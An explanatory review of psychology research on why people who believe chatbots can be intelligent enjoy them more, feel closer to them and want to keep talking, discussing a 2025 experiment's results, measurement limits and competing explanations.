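# Why people who believe chatbots are intelligent enjoy them more, feel closer to them and want to keep talking

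## What believing a chatbot is intelligent means, and how closeness is measured

A chatbot is a computer program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. Most current chatbots run on large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text how to continue what a user types. People use them to write code and plan meals, but also to talk about loneliness, grief or a bad day at work. Some companies sell chatbots, such as Replika, as companions.

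How users respond to chatbots may depend partly on what they already believe about them. Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel (2025), in *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions*, found that people who agreed more strongly that chatbots can be intelligent also enjoyed their conversations more, felt closer to the chatbot and had more desire to continue. "Intelligent", "closer" and "desire to continue" each stand for a particular question on a questionnaire, so it is easy to read too much into the result.

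### Four different beliefs

Cox and colleagues measured belief in chatbot intelligence with the statement "I believe chatbots can be intelligent". Before talking to a chatbot, users rate their agreement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The statement is about chatbots in general, and it is open to interpretation. Two people may both pick 6 when one has in mind a program that solves equations and the other a program that grasps what people mean. Because the statement says "can", even someone who finds most chatbots unintelligent could agree with it on the strength of the best ones.

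Ana then talks to one particular chatbot for 15 minutes and finds it rather slow to understand her. If the researcher asks how intelligent that chatbot is, she might answer 4. This is perceived intelligence, a judgement of a single machine, usually made after some contact with it. Robot researchers have measured it for years. *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference* (Phillips and de Visser, 2026) lists it among the five scales of the Godspeed questionnaire, which people fill in about a specific robot. The paper separates these ratings from measures of a person's stable tendency to see human qualities in technology, animals and nature.

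A person's belief about AI in general can differ from their judgement of a particular chatbot. Banks and Li (2026), in *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability*, measured both in the same people. Participants first rated the ability of AI in general to do things like plan, remember and communicate, giving it an average of 4.24 out of 7. After a fifteen-minute conversation with a Replika companion named Jackie, they rated Jackie's ability at 3.92.

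Cox and colleagues used a separate statement to measure belief that chatbots can feel, "I believe chatbots can have real feelings", and Ana picks 2 for it. Her combination of answers is common. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) had 410 American adults rate how capable ChatGPT is of twenty mental states, on a scale from 1 to 100. Ratings averaged about 59 for the ten states related to thinking, such as memory, planning, reasoning and deciding, and about 12 for the ten related to feeling, such as happiness, fear, guilt and hope.

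Ana also does not believe that she is talking to a human being. Users today often credit a machine with a good deal of mind while knowing that it is a machine. This differs from the mathematician Alan Turing's view, as summarised in *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007), that a computer has a mind if an observer cannot tell that it is not human. One participant in the study by Cox and colleagues felt comfortable sharing information because the chatbot was not a real person and could not really judge. Another called it a good listener and felt some closeness, though not very much, because its empathy was not real.

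### How people divide up a mind

Psychologists use the term mind perception for seeing something as having mental capacities, whether or not it has them. Until 2007 they had mostly treated it as a single scale from stones to adult humans. Gray and colleagues tested this assumption with 2,399 completed online surveys. Each survey presented thirteen characters, including a baby, a frog, a family dog, a dead woman, God, the respondent and a sociable robot called Kismet. In each survey, the respondent compared all 78 pairs of characters on one capacity or one personal judgement, such as whether a five-year-old girl is more or less able to feel pain than a chimpanzee.

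The researchers then looked for capacities that rose and fell together from character to character, and found that the eighteen capacities formed two groups. Eleven, which they called "experience", included hunger, fear, pain, pleasure, joy and consciousness. The other seven, which they called "agency", were self-control, morality, memory, emotion recognition, planning, communication and thought. People judge both a *capacity to feel* (experience) and a *capacity to think* (agency), and they can grant one without the other. They saw God, for example, as having a great deal of agency and little experience.

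People counted emotion recognition as a thinking ability, like planning and memory, rather than as a feeling. Ana can therefore be impressed by how well a chatbot notices that she is sad and adjusts its reply, and still give it a 2 for feelings.

Respondents tended to like characters more when they rated them higher in agency or experience. They also thought characters high in agency were more deserving of punishment for causing a death, and found it more painful to imagine harming characters high in experience.

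The two-way split between thinking and feeling has held up reasonably well for chatbots. The 2007 study included only one machine, Kismet, among its thirteen characters. Colombatto and colleagues found the same two groups in ratings of ChatGPT alone, though they had chosen their twenty mental states to represent those groups. Their participants' ratings of consciousness were also related to both groups, much more strongly to feeling than to thinking, so the two are not fully separate. Other psychologists prefer three dimensions, such as the body, heart and mind scheme that Banks and Li mention, but two are enough for a question about belief in intelligence.

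### Human traits, good intentions and trust

Anthropomorphism is a broader idea than mind perception. Phillips and de Visser follow a standard definition of it as attributing human properties, characteristics or mental states to something that is not human. They firmly distinguish it from humanlike design, which is the features a maker builds in to imitate people. A designer can give a robot eyes, but anthropomorphism happens in the person looking at it, so people can attribute quite different things to the same design. When a robot backs away from an approaching person, for example, one observer may conclude that it is frightened and another that it is being polite.

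On this definition, anthropomorphism need not be an error. The definition is also so broad that Ana's belief in chatbot intelligence arguably already counts as anthropomorphism, since reasoning is a mental capacity and the chatbot is not human. Saying that the belief produces closeness *through* anthropomorphism is therefore circular unless "anthropomorphism" means something more, such as seeing a personality or emotions in the machine.

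People also judge each other, and apparently machines, on two qualities that have less to do with inner life. Fiske, Cuddy and Glick, in *Universal dimensions of social cognition*, call them warmth and competence. Warmth is whether someone means well or ill, and competence is whether they can act on those intentions. The 2024 review *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence* applies both to AI, where competence means doing what users need and warmth means showing good intentions towards them. Competence is close to the capacity to think, but warmth is not the same as the capacity to feel. Ana may find her chatbot well-meaning because its replies always take her side, and still doubt that it feels anything.

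Trust can also be divided into two kinds. In *Affect- and Cognition-Based Trust as Foundations for Interpersonal Cooperation in Organizations*, McAllister (1995) studied 194 managers and professionals. He defined trust between people as being confident in, and willing to act on, another person's words, actions and decisions. He distinguished cognition-based trust, which rests on evidence that a colleague is reliable, from affect-based trust, which rests on mutual care and concern. He expected affect-based trust to require some cognition-based trust first, because kindness from someone who has not yet proved reliable can look like ingratiation.

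Shang, Hsieh and Shah (2024), in *Trusting Your AI Agent Emotionally and Cognitively*, applied the distinction between cognitive and affective trust to AI. They had 151 people read short descriptions of human and AI assistants and rate them on pairs of opposite adjectives. Ratings on pairs such as incompetent–competent and unreliable–reliable grouped together as cognitive trust, while those on pairs such as apathetic–empathetic and ignoring–caring grouped together as affective trust. The two kinds of trust were distinct but strongly correlated, at 0.78 (1 would be a perfect correlation). In a follow-up, 44 people compared two chatbots' replies to a lonely user. The researchers had used ChatGPT to write replies that differed in emotional appeal. On a seven-point scale, the more caring chatbot scored 0.95 points higher on affective trust, but also 0.80 points higher on cognitive trust. People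 who find a chatbot caring tend to find it competent too, so it is hard to tell which kind of trust leads to closeness.

### What the questionnaires record

Enjoyment is the simplest of the three outcomes. After each conversation, Cox and colleagues had participants rate the statement "I enjoyed talking to the chatbot" from 1 to 7. People can generally tell whether they enjoyed a conversation, though a single rating doesn't show whether they felt amusement, comfort or relief.

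Closeness is harder to put into words, so the researchers measured it with pictures. The Inclusion of Other in the Self scale consists of seven pairs of circles, with one circle for the respondent and one for the other party. The circles are separate in the first pair and overlap more in each later pair until they almost coincide. The respondent chooses the pair that best describes the relationship. This takes less than a minute, but it does not measure why the respondent feels close.

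The circle scale is crude but performs well. In *Measuring the Closeness of Relationships*, Gächter, Starmer and Tufano (2015) compared it with six other measures of closeness in three online studies with 772 participants. People who chose more overlap scored higher on all six, and an index built from several of these measures correlated with the circle scores at 0.85. Scores also predicted whether romantic relationships would still be intact three months later, according to the abstract of the original 1992 studies, which is included in Good Medicine's printable copy of the test, *The Inclusion of Other in the Self Scale (IOS)*.

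In a study by Gächter and colleagues, participants averaged 5.2 for the person closest to them, 3.7 for a friend and 2.3 for an acquaintance. Participants in a study by Cox and colleagues averaged 2.60 for the chatbot after one conversation and 2.89 after a second one the next day, a little above an acquaintance and well below a friend. The comparison is rough, because different people answered in the two studies and respondents tend to avoid the lowest pictures. Still, "felt closer" in this research mostly refers to changes in the lower half of the scale.

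The researchers also measured desire to continue with a single statement, "I would want to continue talking to the chatbot". Participants could agree with it without having to talk any further. The conversations lasted about four minutes on average, and participants were invited and paid to come back for the second one, so their return is weak evidence of what they would have done unprompted. Someone may sincerely want to continue but then forget, get busy or decide not to pay for a subscription. A person may also keep opening an app out of habit while wishing to stop.

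People's stated trust in a chatbot does not always match their behavior. Colombatto and colleagues let participants revise their answers to general-knowledge questions after seeing advice that supposedly came from ChatGPT. People who thought ChatGPT was more conscious said they trusted it more, but they were no more likely to take its advice. Self-reports can still be informative, since stated trust in the advice on this task correlated at 0.58 with following it.

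### ELIZA and today's chatbots

People responded emotionally to chatbots long before chatbots were capable. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published a program called ELIZA, whose best-known version imitated a psychotherapist. It searched each sentence for a keyword, swapped words such as "my" for "your", and fitted the rest into a stock phrase, without understanding any of it. A user who typed that she needed some help got back a question about what it would mean to her to get it. When ELIZA found no keyword, it returned a filler such as "please go on".

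In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Weizenbaum recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on ELIZA for months and knew it was a program, began a conversation with it and soon asked him to leave the room. So people can respond personally to a machine that is not intelligent, even when they know it is not a person. Nobody measured how intelligent she believed ELIZA was.

Calling a chatbot intelligent is better justified today than it was with ELIZA, because current models write working computer programs and solve difficult problems in mathematics. Shang and colleagues cite research in which even GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, did very well at identifying and describing emotions, a skill that people group with thinking. Given these abilities, Ana's rating of 6 out of 7 for intelligence seems quite reasonable.

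No comparable demonstration could settle whether her 2 for feelings is correct. Colombatto and colleagues say scientists dispute whether current AI systems are conscious, and Banks and Li note that prominent AI scientists and companies publicly disagree about whether machines could achieve anything like consciousness.

### Going together and causing

Suppose a survey finds that dog owners know more of their neighbours than other people do. This is an association, meaning that the two things go together. Owning a dog may cause people to meet their neighbours, most obviously through the daily walk. The walk would then be a *mediator*, a step through which one thing affects another. If so, owners who leave the walking to someone else should know about as many neighbours as people without dogs.

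But perhaps people who have lived in one place for twenty years are more likely both to get a dog and to know their neighbours. Length of residence would then be a *confounder*, a third factor that influences both and links them even if dogs have no effect. Knowing the neighbours could also lead people to get a dog, since it is easier to take one on when a friendly neighbour can look after it during the holidays. Handing out dogs at random would separate these possibilities, because it would spread long-time residents and friendly neighbours evenly between those who got a dog and those who did not.

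A third variable could also explain the link between believing chatbots are intelligent and feeling close to one. Trust is a possible mediator. If Ana believes that chatbots are intelligent, she may rely on what one tells her and, in time, feel close to it. Enthusiasm for technology is a possible confounder, since it could raise both her opinion of chatbots and her enjoyment of them. Cox and colleagues asked about the belief before the first conversation, so that conversation cannot have produced the answer, though earlier pleasant chats with other chatbots could have.

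## The 2025 experiment that found the link

Cox and colleagues wanted to know whether people confide more easily in a chatbot that forgets them or in one that remembers them. People sometimes tell a stranger on a train things they would keep from a colleague, because they will never meet the stranger again. Friends, though, tend to confide more as they get to know each other. Chatbot designers have mostly aimed for something like friendship, and the researchers tested whether a chatbot that is more like a stranger might suit some conversations better. They included the statement about belief in chatbot intelligence only as one of a few background questions.

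### Two short chats

The participants were 127 American adults, with an average age of 36, whom the researchers recruited through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Each of them first rated "I believe chatbots can be intelligent" and answered the other background questions. They then had two short chats about a day apart. (Nine more people came only for the first chat, and the analysis leaves them out.)

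Sixty-three participants talked to a chatbot that introduced itself as a friendly stranger. In its opening messages, it said it would remember nothing, so it would have no prior judgement of them the next time they talked. The other 64 talked to a chatbot that introduced itself as a friendly companion and promised to remember what they said and get to know them. On the second day, this group also saw the transcript of their first chat above the new one. These introductions are an example of *framing*, a description of a chatbot meant to change what people believe about it.

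One of the two chats was emotional, with four questions on topics such as loneliness and lost relationships that still hurt. The other was factual, with four questions on topics such as favourite music or a dish the person had cooked recently. Half the participants had the emotional chat first.

Almost everything the chatbot wrote came from a fixed script. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, added only a sentence or two acknowledging each answer, with instructions to be empathetic and validating. The script then moved on to the next question, whatever the person had said. The chatbot therefore had little chance to show intelligence, and it behaved in much the same way towards everyone. If believers rated it more highly, that was probably not because their chatbot was cleverer.

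The framing mattered mainly in combination with the order of the chats. When the emotional questions came first, people felt more comfortable opening up to the stranger (about 5.9 out of 7) than to the companion (5.2), and some of the companion's users found its questions intrusive. When the factual questions came first, the companion did better. Its users rated their wish to continue about one point higher after each chat, and their enjoyment of the second chat 0.9 points higher. One said that starting with safe topics such as books and music made it easier to open up later.

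### What a point of belief was worth

Belief in chatbot intelligence was associated with the length of people's replies, as well as with enjoyment, closeness and desire to continue. Each coefficient in the table is the average difference in an outcome associated with one extra point of belief, holding the statistical model's other variables constant. The standard error indicates how far the coefficient could be off by chance, and the true value probably lies within two standard errors of the coefficient. Cox and colleagues report the coefficients, standard errors and t values, and the last two columns are calculated from these.

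| Outcome | Coefficient | Standard error | t value | Approximate partial correlation | Difference for three points of belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment (1–7) | 0.397 | 0.084 | 4.71 | 0.39 | 1.2 points |
| Desire to continue (1–7) | 0.454 | 0.091 | 5.02 | 0.42 | 1.4 points |
| Closeness (1–7) | 0.318 | 0.083 | 3.84 | 0.33 | 1.0 points |
| Reply length (words) | −7.382 | 2.277 | −3.24 | −0.28 | 22 words fewer |

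Suppose Ana rated chatbot intelligence at 6, Ben rated it at 3, and they are alike in everything else the model includes. If Ben rates his enjoyment at 4.5, the best guess for Ana's is 5.7. Her desire to continue should be about 1.4 points higher than his and her closeness about 1.0 points higher, and she should write about 22 fewer words per chat.

A one-point difference in closeness is fairly large, given that the two chats averaged only 2.6 and 2.9. It is most of the difference that Gächter and colleagues found between how close people feel to an acquaintance and to a friend.

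These are averages, and individuals varied widely. Ben would enjoy the chat more than Ana in about three of every ten such pairs, by a rough calculation from the published figures.

Points and words are different units, so the coefficients do not show which link is strongest. Partial correlations do, since they all run from −1 to 1. A partial correlation measures how closely two things go together after allowing for the other variables in the model, and a t value gives an approximation to it:

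r ≈ t / √(t² + df)

Here df is the degrees of freedom, roughly the number of participants minus the number of quantities the model estimates about them. It is about 121 in each case. For enjoyment, the formula gives 4.71 / √(4.71² + 121.1) = 4.71 / 11.97, or about 0.39. Squaring this gives 0.15, so belief accounts for about 15% of the differences between people in enjoyment that the rest of the model doesn't explain. The shares are 17% for desire to continue, 11% for closeness and 8% for reply length. By the usual conventions in psychology, these links are medium-sized, and belief leaves most of the differences unexplained.

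The framing made less difference. Averaged over both chats, the companion's users rated their enjoyment 0.31 points higher than the stranger's users (5.29 against 4.98) and their desire to continue 0.40 points higher (5.00 against 4.60). Neither difference was statistically significant, meaning that chance could easily have produced it. A one-point difference in belief was associated with slightly larger differences than these.

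This comparison slightly understates the importance of the framing. The overall effect was small partly because the companion did better in one order of chats and slightly worse in the other. When the factual chat came first, the companion's advantage was as large as the difference associated with more than two points of belief. With only about 64 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a true overall difference of half a point. Only the framing result clearly shows cause and effect, because the researchers decided who met which chatbot but didn't assign participants their beliefs.

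### Why believers wrote less

The believers wrote less to the chatbot even though they felt closer to it, whereas people usually say more to those they feel close to. They wrote 22 fewer words, which is more than a quarter of the roughly 77 words that participants wrote in an average chat.

Cox and colleagues suggest that people leave out details when they trust the other party to fill them in. Someone who thinks a chatbot is clever might type "mostly old jazz" and assume it knows roughly which musicians that covers. To support this idea, the researchers cite work on human conversation and one chatbot study, *Comparing How a Chatbot References User Utterances from Previous Chatting Sessions* (Cox, Lee and Ooi, 2023).

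The chatbot study gives the idea little support. Its 169 participants talked to a chatbot about dental flossing once a week for three weeks. One version quoted what they had written the week before, another paraphrased it, and a third referred to their earlier chats only in general terms. People found the first two versions more intelligent, but the length of their replies did not differ between versions. One interviewee who had used the third version said they kept their sentences as simple as possible so that the chatbot could recognise them. They simplified because they doubted the chatbot's ability, which is roughly the reverse of what the idea predicts. The study does not refute the idea either, because it measured how intelligent people found a particular chatbot, not what they believed about chatbots in general.

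The content of the replies might show why believers wrote shorter ones. If believers left out only what a clever listener could work out, their replies should convey the same information in fewer words. If they made less effort, or were simply used to typing short messages to chatbots, their replies might convey less. Cox and colleagues logged the replies and counted the words, but they did not examine the content.

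### Doubts about the chatbot's feelings

The researchers also asked participants to explain their ratings in their own words. Several of the explanations they report concern the chatbot's feelings or lack of them, and these doubts had opposite effects.

Doubt made some participants feel less close to the chatbot. One said there was no chance of spontaneously learning that it liked or disliked something, because it could not have such feelings. Others felt less close because it had no experiences of its own to draw on. But the same doubt made talking easier for others. One participant, who had worried about other people using confidences against them, found it pleasant to talk to something without many problems of its own and wrote, "I didn't feel like a burden".

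The effects can occur in the same person, who may feel both safe with a chatbot and distant from it because nobody is there. If so, a simple correlation between belief in feelings and, for example, willingness to disclose could be near zero even though the belief matters a good deal to individuals. Cox and colleagues asked participants whether chatbots can have real feelings but report no numerical result for that statement, so we can't tell whether they tested it and found nothing. The coefficients in the table concern only belief in intelligence.

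### Where the belief statements came from

Cox and colleagues credit the statements about intelligence and feelings to Liu and Sundar's *Should Machines Express Sympathy and Empathy?* (2018), which reports two experiments with a chatbot that gave medical advice on a sensitive personal matter. According to Penn State's account of the research, *Empathetic machines favored by skeptics but might creep out believers*, 88 volunteers each used one of four versions. One version only gave advice. Another added sympathy, for instance by saying that it was sorry to hear of the problem. The other two expressed empathy, one by remarking that such an issue can be disturbing and the other by claiming to understand the user's anxiety.

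People generally preferred the sympathetic version and the one that claimed to understand their anxiety. But those who thought machines could have emotions reacted negatively to both. Liu and Sundar found that the preference for sympathy was strongest among users who were initially sceptical about machines' social and cognitive abilities. Liu thought that people who did not believe in machine emotion took the kind words as a courtesy.

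In that research, people who believed in machine emotion reacted less favourably when machines displayed it. This does not contradict the 2025 finding about belief in intelligence, but it does count against a general rule that the more mind people see in a machine, the more they like it. The 2025 chatbot was also instructed to be empathetic, so it could have put off participants who believed it had feelings while pleasing those who only thought it clever.

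### An earlier version of the finding

Cox and Ooi (2022) used the same two belief statements as the 2025 experiment, but with "robots" instead of "chatbots", in *Does Chatbot Language Formality Affect Users' Self-Disclosure?*. They mainly studied whether a chatbot should write formally or casually when it asks for personal information. Cox's doctoral thesis, *Incorporating Different Verbal Cues to Improve Text-Based Computer-Delivered Health Messaging* (2024), includes this work and reports the results for belief.

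Both studies used American workers on the online task site Amazon Mechanical Turk. In the first, 187 people read an exchange in which a chatbot helping someone find life insurance asked for that person's income, credit score or medical history. The readers then rated how much they would enjoy talking to it. In the second, 156 people chatted briefly about flossing with a chatbot whose lines the researchers had written in advance. In both studies, people who believed that robots can be intelligent gave higher ratings for enjoyment. They also found the chatbot warmer, more competent and more appropriate in tone.

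The link between belief and enjoyment has appeared in three separate samples, including one of people who had only read a conversation and one of people whose chatbot did not use a language model. The 2022 participants rated the belief statements at the end, when a pleasant chat could already have improved their opinion of robots. The link still appeared in 2025, when participants rated the statements first, so the chat could not have influenced their ratings. Cox reports only significance levels for the earlier studies, without coefficients, so readers cannot check whether the link was equally strong in those studies.

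The other links have less support. The flossing study measured how much people wanted to continue and how many words they wrote, but Cox reports no link between belief and either measure. Cox does report that people who considered flossing important wanted more to continue and wrote longer replies, so Cox would probably have reported a similar result for belief if there had been one. Neither of the 2022 studies measured closeness. *Watching AI Think* (Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues, 2026) used the belief statements again, but only to check that its experimental groups were alike.

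In both 2022 studies, people who believed that robots can have feelings also tended to report more enjoyment, and in the first they were more willing to disclose information. These findings make it a bigger gap that the 2025 experiment reported no result for this belief. Cox also warns against concluding that designers should lead people to expect an intelligent chatbot, since another team had found that people liked a chatbot more when they expected little of it.

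### How well the result holds up

A single statement is a noisy measure of a belief, and a longer questionnaire would average out some of the noise. This noise usually makes a link look weaker than it is, so the true correlations could be higher than those in the table.

The shared question format could have the opposite effect. Some people tend to agree with any statement in a questionnaire, and they would score high on belief, enjoyment and desire to continue. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Belief was also linked to closeness, which people rated by choosing a picture, and to the number of words they wrote. Participants rated their comfort and honesty on agreement scales too, yet Cox and colleagues report no link between belief and either of those.

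The researchers asked three main questions, about the framing and the type of disclosure, and made no prediction about belief. When researchers look through many possible links, a few will seem significant by luck. The study had six outcomes and at least five background measures (the two beliefs, a scale of how readily people disclose distress, age and gender), which makes at least 30 possible links. A strict correction for 30 tests would lower the usual significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.0017. All four results for belief in intelligence still pass, though reply length only just does (p = 0.0015), so luck is a poor explanation for the results as a group. But the four results don't confirm the link independently, because the same people supplied all of them and someone who enjoys a chat will usually want more of it.

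Cox and colleagues list framing, type of disclosure and session number as the statistical model's main variables, but they do not say whether it also controlled for the belief that chatbots can feel. If it did not, part of the apparent effect of believing that chatbots can think may come from believing that they can feel. The two beliefs could well be correlated, even though far more people believe that chatbots can think.

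The sample limits how widely the result applies. The researchers chose only Americans, because cultures differ in how much people disclose and to whom. They also required participants to have completed more than 150 earlier tasks on Prolific, so all of them were practised survey-takers. Everyone had accepted a task titled "Talk to a chatbot about yourself", which people who dislike chatbots may well have skipped. Participants were also paid to answer a researcher's questions on a computer for a few minutes. The link could be stronger or weaker for someone who opens a companion app at night because they are lonely.

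Cox and colleagues write in their summary that participants' beliefs about chatbots "impacted perceptions". The experiment cannot support this causal claim, because the researchers did not try to change what participants believed about chatbot intelligence.

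## Theories of why the belief and the feelings go together

Ana starts with a higher opinion of chatbots than Ben does, and after a short chat she feels closer to the chatbot than he does. Her opinion may have caused the feeling, and psychologists have described several ways it could. Or her opinion may have had no effect, and something else may have led her both to think highly of chatbots and to enjoy this one.

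### Seeing more than intelligence

The most familiar explanation is anthropomorphism. *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives on Anthropomorphising Large Language Model-Based Conversational Agents* (2026) distinguishes attributing thought and understanding to a chatbot from attributing empathy and care to it. Ana's belief that the chatbot is intelligent could lead her to believe that it cares, which could make her feel closer to it. Attributing thought to the chatbot can't be this intermediate step, because it is the same as believing that the chatbot is intelligent.

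In *On seeing human*, Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo (2007) proposed three reasons why people see human qualities in other things. People know a lot about being human, and they use that knowledge to interpret unfamiliar things it seems to fit. They also want to understand and predict how a thing will behave, and treating it as a person with aims is a quick way to do so. Finally, they want company, so they are more likely to see a person in a machine when they lack it.

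One theory is that believing a chatbot is intelligent affects people's feelings mainly by leading them to draw on what they know about other people. The only good reasoners they know are human, so a chatbot they think can reason reminds them of a person. They then assume it has other human traits they cannot see, perhaps a sense of humour or an interest in them. This would make talking to it feel like spending time with someone they can feel close to.

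Epley's research gives some support to the idea that this is more than a figure of speech. According to Chicago Booth, the business school where he works, people considering objects used the same parts of the brain that they use to infer other people's mental states. This does not show that they would have said the objects had minds.

The weak step in this theory is the assumption that people who think a chatbot is intelligent go on to infer that it has feelings. Most people credit ChatGPT with far more thought than feeling, so they evidently infer little. Still, people who credit AI with more thought also tend to credit it with more feeling. Among the 46 participants in Banks and Li's study, the two ratings of AI in general correlated at 0.48 before they interacted with the chatbot. This correlation makes it more likely that belief in a chatbot's feelings explains part of the link between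 thinking it is intelligent and enjoying it or feeling close to it.

In *Perceived AGI*, Cochinescu (2026) doubts that a chatbot's ability gives people the impression that it has an inner life. He argues that a language model can answer everything well and still seem flat, because people infer a mind from other things. He suggests that these are a sense of time passing between conversations, a willingness to admit mistakes, a recognisable character that does not repeat itself, and partiality towards a particular user. He offers no data for this proposal. If he is right, a person could rate chatbots 7 out of 7 for intelligence and still not feel that they have an inner life.

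To test the anthropomorphism explanation, researchers could compare people who see the same amount of personality and emotion in a chatbot. If the explanation is right, those who rate chatbot intelligence at 6 should feel no closer to the chatbot than those who rate it at 3. If they do feel closer, something other than anthropomorphism contributes to the closeness.

Loneliness could explain both the belief and the feelings. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) cites research in which lonelier people anthropomorphised chatbots more, trusted them more and felt more connected to them. If loneliness also makes people think more highly of chatbots' abilities, it could produce the whole link, and Ana's belief would be a by-product of loneliness.

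### Feeling understood

People feel close to those who seem to understand them. Laurenceau, Barrett and Pietromonaco (1998), in *Intimacy as an interpersonal process*, studied three parts of intimacy between people: telling the other person about yourself, hearing about them in return, and finding them responsive. A responsive partner is one who seems to grasp what you mean, respect it and care about it.

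People who believe a chatbot can understand them may feel closer to it because its replies make them feel understood. Suppose Ana and Ben each tell a chatbot about a friend they have lost, and it replies that this sounds painful. Ana thinks chatbots can grasp what people mean, so she takes the reply as a sign that it has understood her and feels closer to it. Ben takes the reply as a stock phrase, so he doesn't feel understood or any closer. This explanation fits the 2025 experiment well, because everyone received much the same brief acknowledgements, so differences in feeling had to come largely from how people interpreted the replies.

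Two details of the experiment fit less well. Believers wrote shorter replies, which gave the chatbot less to understand. The chatbot also told people almost nothing about itself, and some participants gave this as a reason for not feeling close. Moreover, understanding is only part of responsiveness. A patient may not feel close to a brilliant but cold doctor who understands them perfectly, because they do not feel cared for. Believing that a chatbot is intelligent can explain feeling understood by it, but caring seems to require good intentions or a capacity to feel.

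The chatbot's behaviour alone might also produce the feelings. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a paper on teenagers who rely too much on companion chatbots, warns designers that attentive, tailored replies can make users feel strongly understood and deepen their attachment. If such replies affect believers and sceptics alike, belief explains little of how users feel.

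An experiment could show people identical replies, change only how intelligent they believe the chatbot is, and ask how close they feel to it and how well it understood them. If the belief changed how close they felt but not how well understood they felt, this explanation would be wrong.

### Trusting a capable machine

One explanation is that people who think chatbots are capable trust them more. They expect a chatbot to get things right, so they stop checking its replies for misunderstandings and rely on it more comfortably, which makes the conversation easier and more pleasant. Over time, this confidence in the chatbot's ability (cognitive trust) may allow an emotional bond (affective trust) to develop. McAllister expected trust between colleagues to develop in the same order.

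According to a summary of research on machines and trust by The Team W, the researchers expected people to trust a machine more if it seemed to think, as they do with other people, and to be wary of a "mindless" self-driving car or a robot that reads x-rays. In those jobs, the main danger is a mistake. Someone who talks to a chatbot about loneliness may worry more about its maker's motives, and intelligence doesn't ease that worry, because a clever manipulator is worse than a stupid one. One participant in the 2025 experiment thought the companion chatbot was getting friendly but was really just collecting information.

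Cox and colleagues report no link between belief and either comfort or honesty. If trust made people less guarded, believers should have found it easier to talk about themselves. The honesty result means little, because the average was 6.5 out of 7, which left little room for higher scores. Comfort averaged 5.8 and varied more from person to person, so a link as large as the one for enjoyment would probably have shown up. The comfort result therefore counts against trust as the main explanation, at least in a first meeting. Participants also had almost nothing to rely on the chatbot for during a few minutes of questions about music and friends.

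Trust might matter more over months of use, once a chatbot has given advice that turned out well or badly. If trust explains the link, people must become more willing to rely on the chatbot before they feel closer to it. If changing their belief made them feel closer but they still checked its answers as carefully as before, trust could not be what connects belief to closeness.

### Gaining something from a capable partner

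People also value partners who improve their lives. A good teacher or a well-read friend gives a person new ideas and abilities, which the person may come to feel are partly their own. Psychologists call this self-expansion. Banks and Li apply it to AI companions and suggest that believing a chatbot can think leads to a different kind of companionship from believing it can feel. People who believe it can think and plan expect to come away inspired or improved, while those who believe it can feel expect mutual care and a sense of being in tune with it.

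On this account, Ana expects an intelligent partner to have something to offer, so she pays attention, gets something out of the conversation and wants more of it. She doesn't have to believe that the chatbot has an inner life. If this is right, belief in intelligence should matter most for the desire to continue and least for closeness. The 2025 correlations are in that order, but the differences are small enough to be due to chance.

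The chatbot in that experiment gave no advice, however, so it had little to offer. One participant compared the conversation to writing a journal with helpful prompts, a real benefit, but one a printed list of questions could have provided. Perhaps believers were responding to what they hoped to gain from later conversations.

Banks and Li also suggest that this kind of gain depends on the user's sense of purpose. Someone with a strong sense of purpose can see what a capable machine would be good for, while someone without one may agree that it is capable and not care. Believing that a chatbot is intelligent would then matter little to people who find their lives empty, even though they might seem the most likely to turn to one for company.

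Varying a chatbot's real ability is the obvious way to test whether people feel closer to it because of what they gain from it. If they do, people who expected little should still come to like a chatbot that teaches them something, and believers should soon lose interest in one that teaches them nothing. If believing that chatbots are intelligent kept people feeling closer to a useless one, what they gained from it could not explain the feeling.

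### Finding what one expected

Expecting a chatbot to be intelligent could make people enjoy it more or less. Someone who expects clever replies may find an ordinary one clever, or may be disappointed by it. Similarly, someone who has heard that a film is brilliant may notice every good line and forgive the slow parts, or may enjoy it less than a friend who expected nothing.

An explanation that allows both outcomes is useful only if it also predicts when each will happen. A reasonable rule is that people rely on their expectations when something is hard to judge, and are disappointed by obvious failures. The chatbot could hardly get anything wrong in the short, scripted conversations of 2025, so high expectations should have helped. If the chatbot had called Ana by the wrong name and forgotten her previous answer, her high opinion of chatbots might have made her less forgiving than Ben.

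The one clear disappointment in the experiment had nothing to do with intelligence. The stranger chatbot's one-sentence promise to forget led one participant to expect questions about secrets. When it asked about everyday interests instead, they complained that the questions were too broad. Cox and colleagues call this a negative expectancy violation, meaning that the chatbot fell short of what its introduction had led the person to expect.

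Expectation explains enjoyment more easily than closeness. It can explain why Ana finds the replies clever, but another step, such as feeling understood, is needed to explain why she feels closer to the chatbot and chooses circles that overlap more. Expectation would also have to work by making the chatbot seem more intelligent. If it does, believers should rate the chatbot they talked to as more intelligent than sceptics do after the conversation, but Cox and colleagues did not ask for that rating.

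Researchers could test the rule by praising a chatbot's intelligence in advance and then having it make obvious mistakes. People who heard the praise should enjoy the conversation less than people who heard none. If they enjoyed it more, the rule would be wrong.

### Social habits without belief

In the 1990s the communication researcher Clifford Nass and his colleagues asked experienced computer users to take a lesson and a test on a computer, which then praised its own performance. The participants then answered 21 questions about how well it had done. Those who answered on the same computer rated it more highly than those who answered on paper or on another computer across the room, much as people are kinder about a teacher when the teacher is the one asking. People in such experiments firmly denied that they were being polite to a machine.

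In 2000, Nass and Moon reviewed this and similar research. People returned favours to computers, responded to computers' apparent personalities, and thought a television set labelled a specialist showed better programmes than one labelled a generalist. Nass and Moon concluded that anthropomorphism could not explain the results. In their view, people are so practised at social behaviour that a few cues trigger it without their considering what they are dealing with.

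If people follow social scripts automatically, believing that a chatbot is intelligent should not affect how they feel about it. Banks and Li predict that, in that case, drawing people's attention to a machine's mind, or to its lack of one, should not change how suitable a companion they find it.

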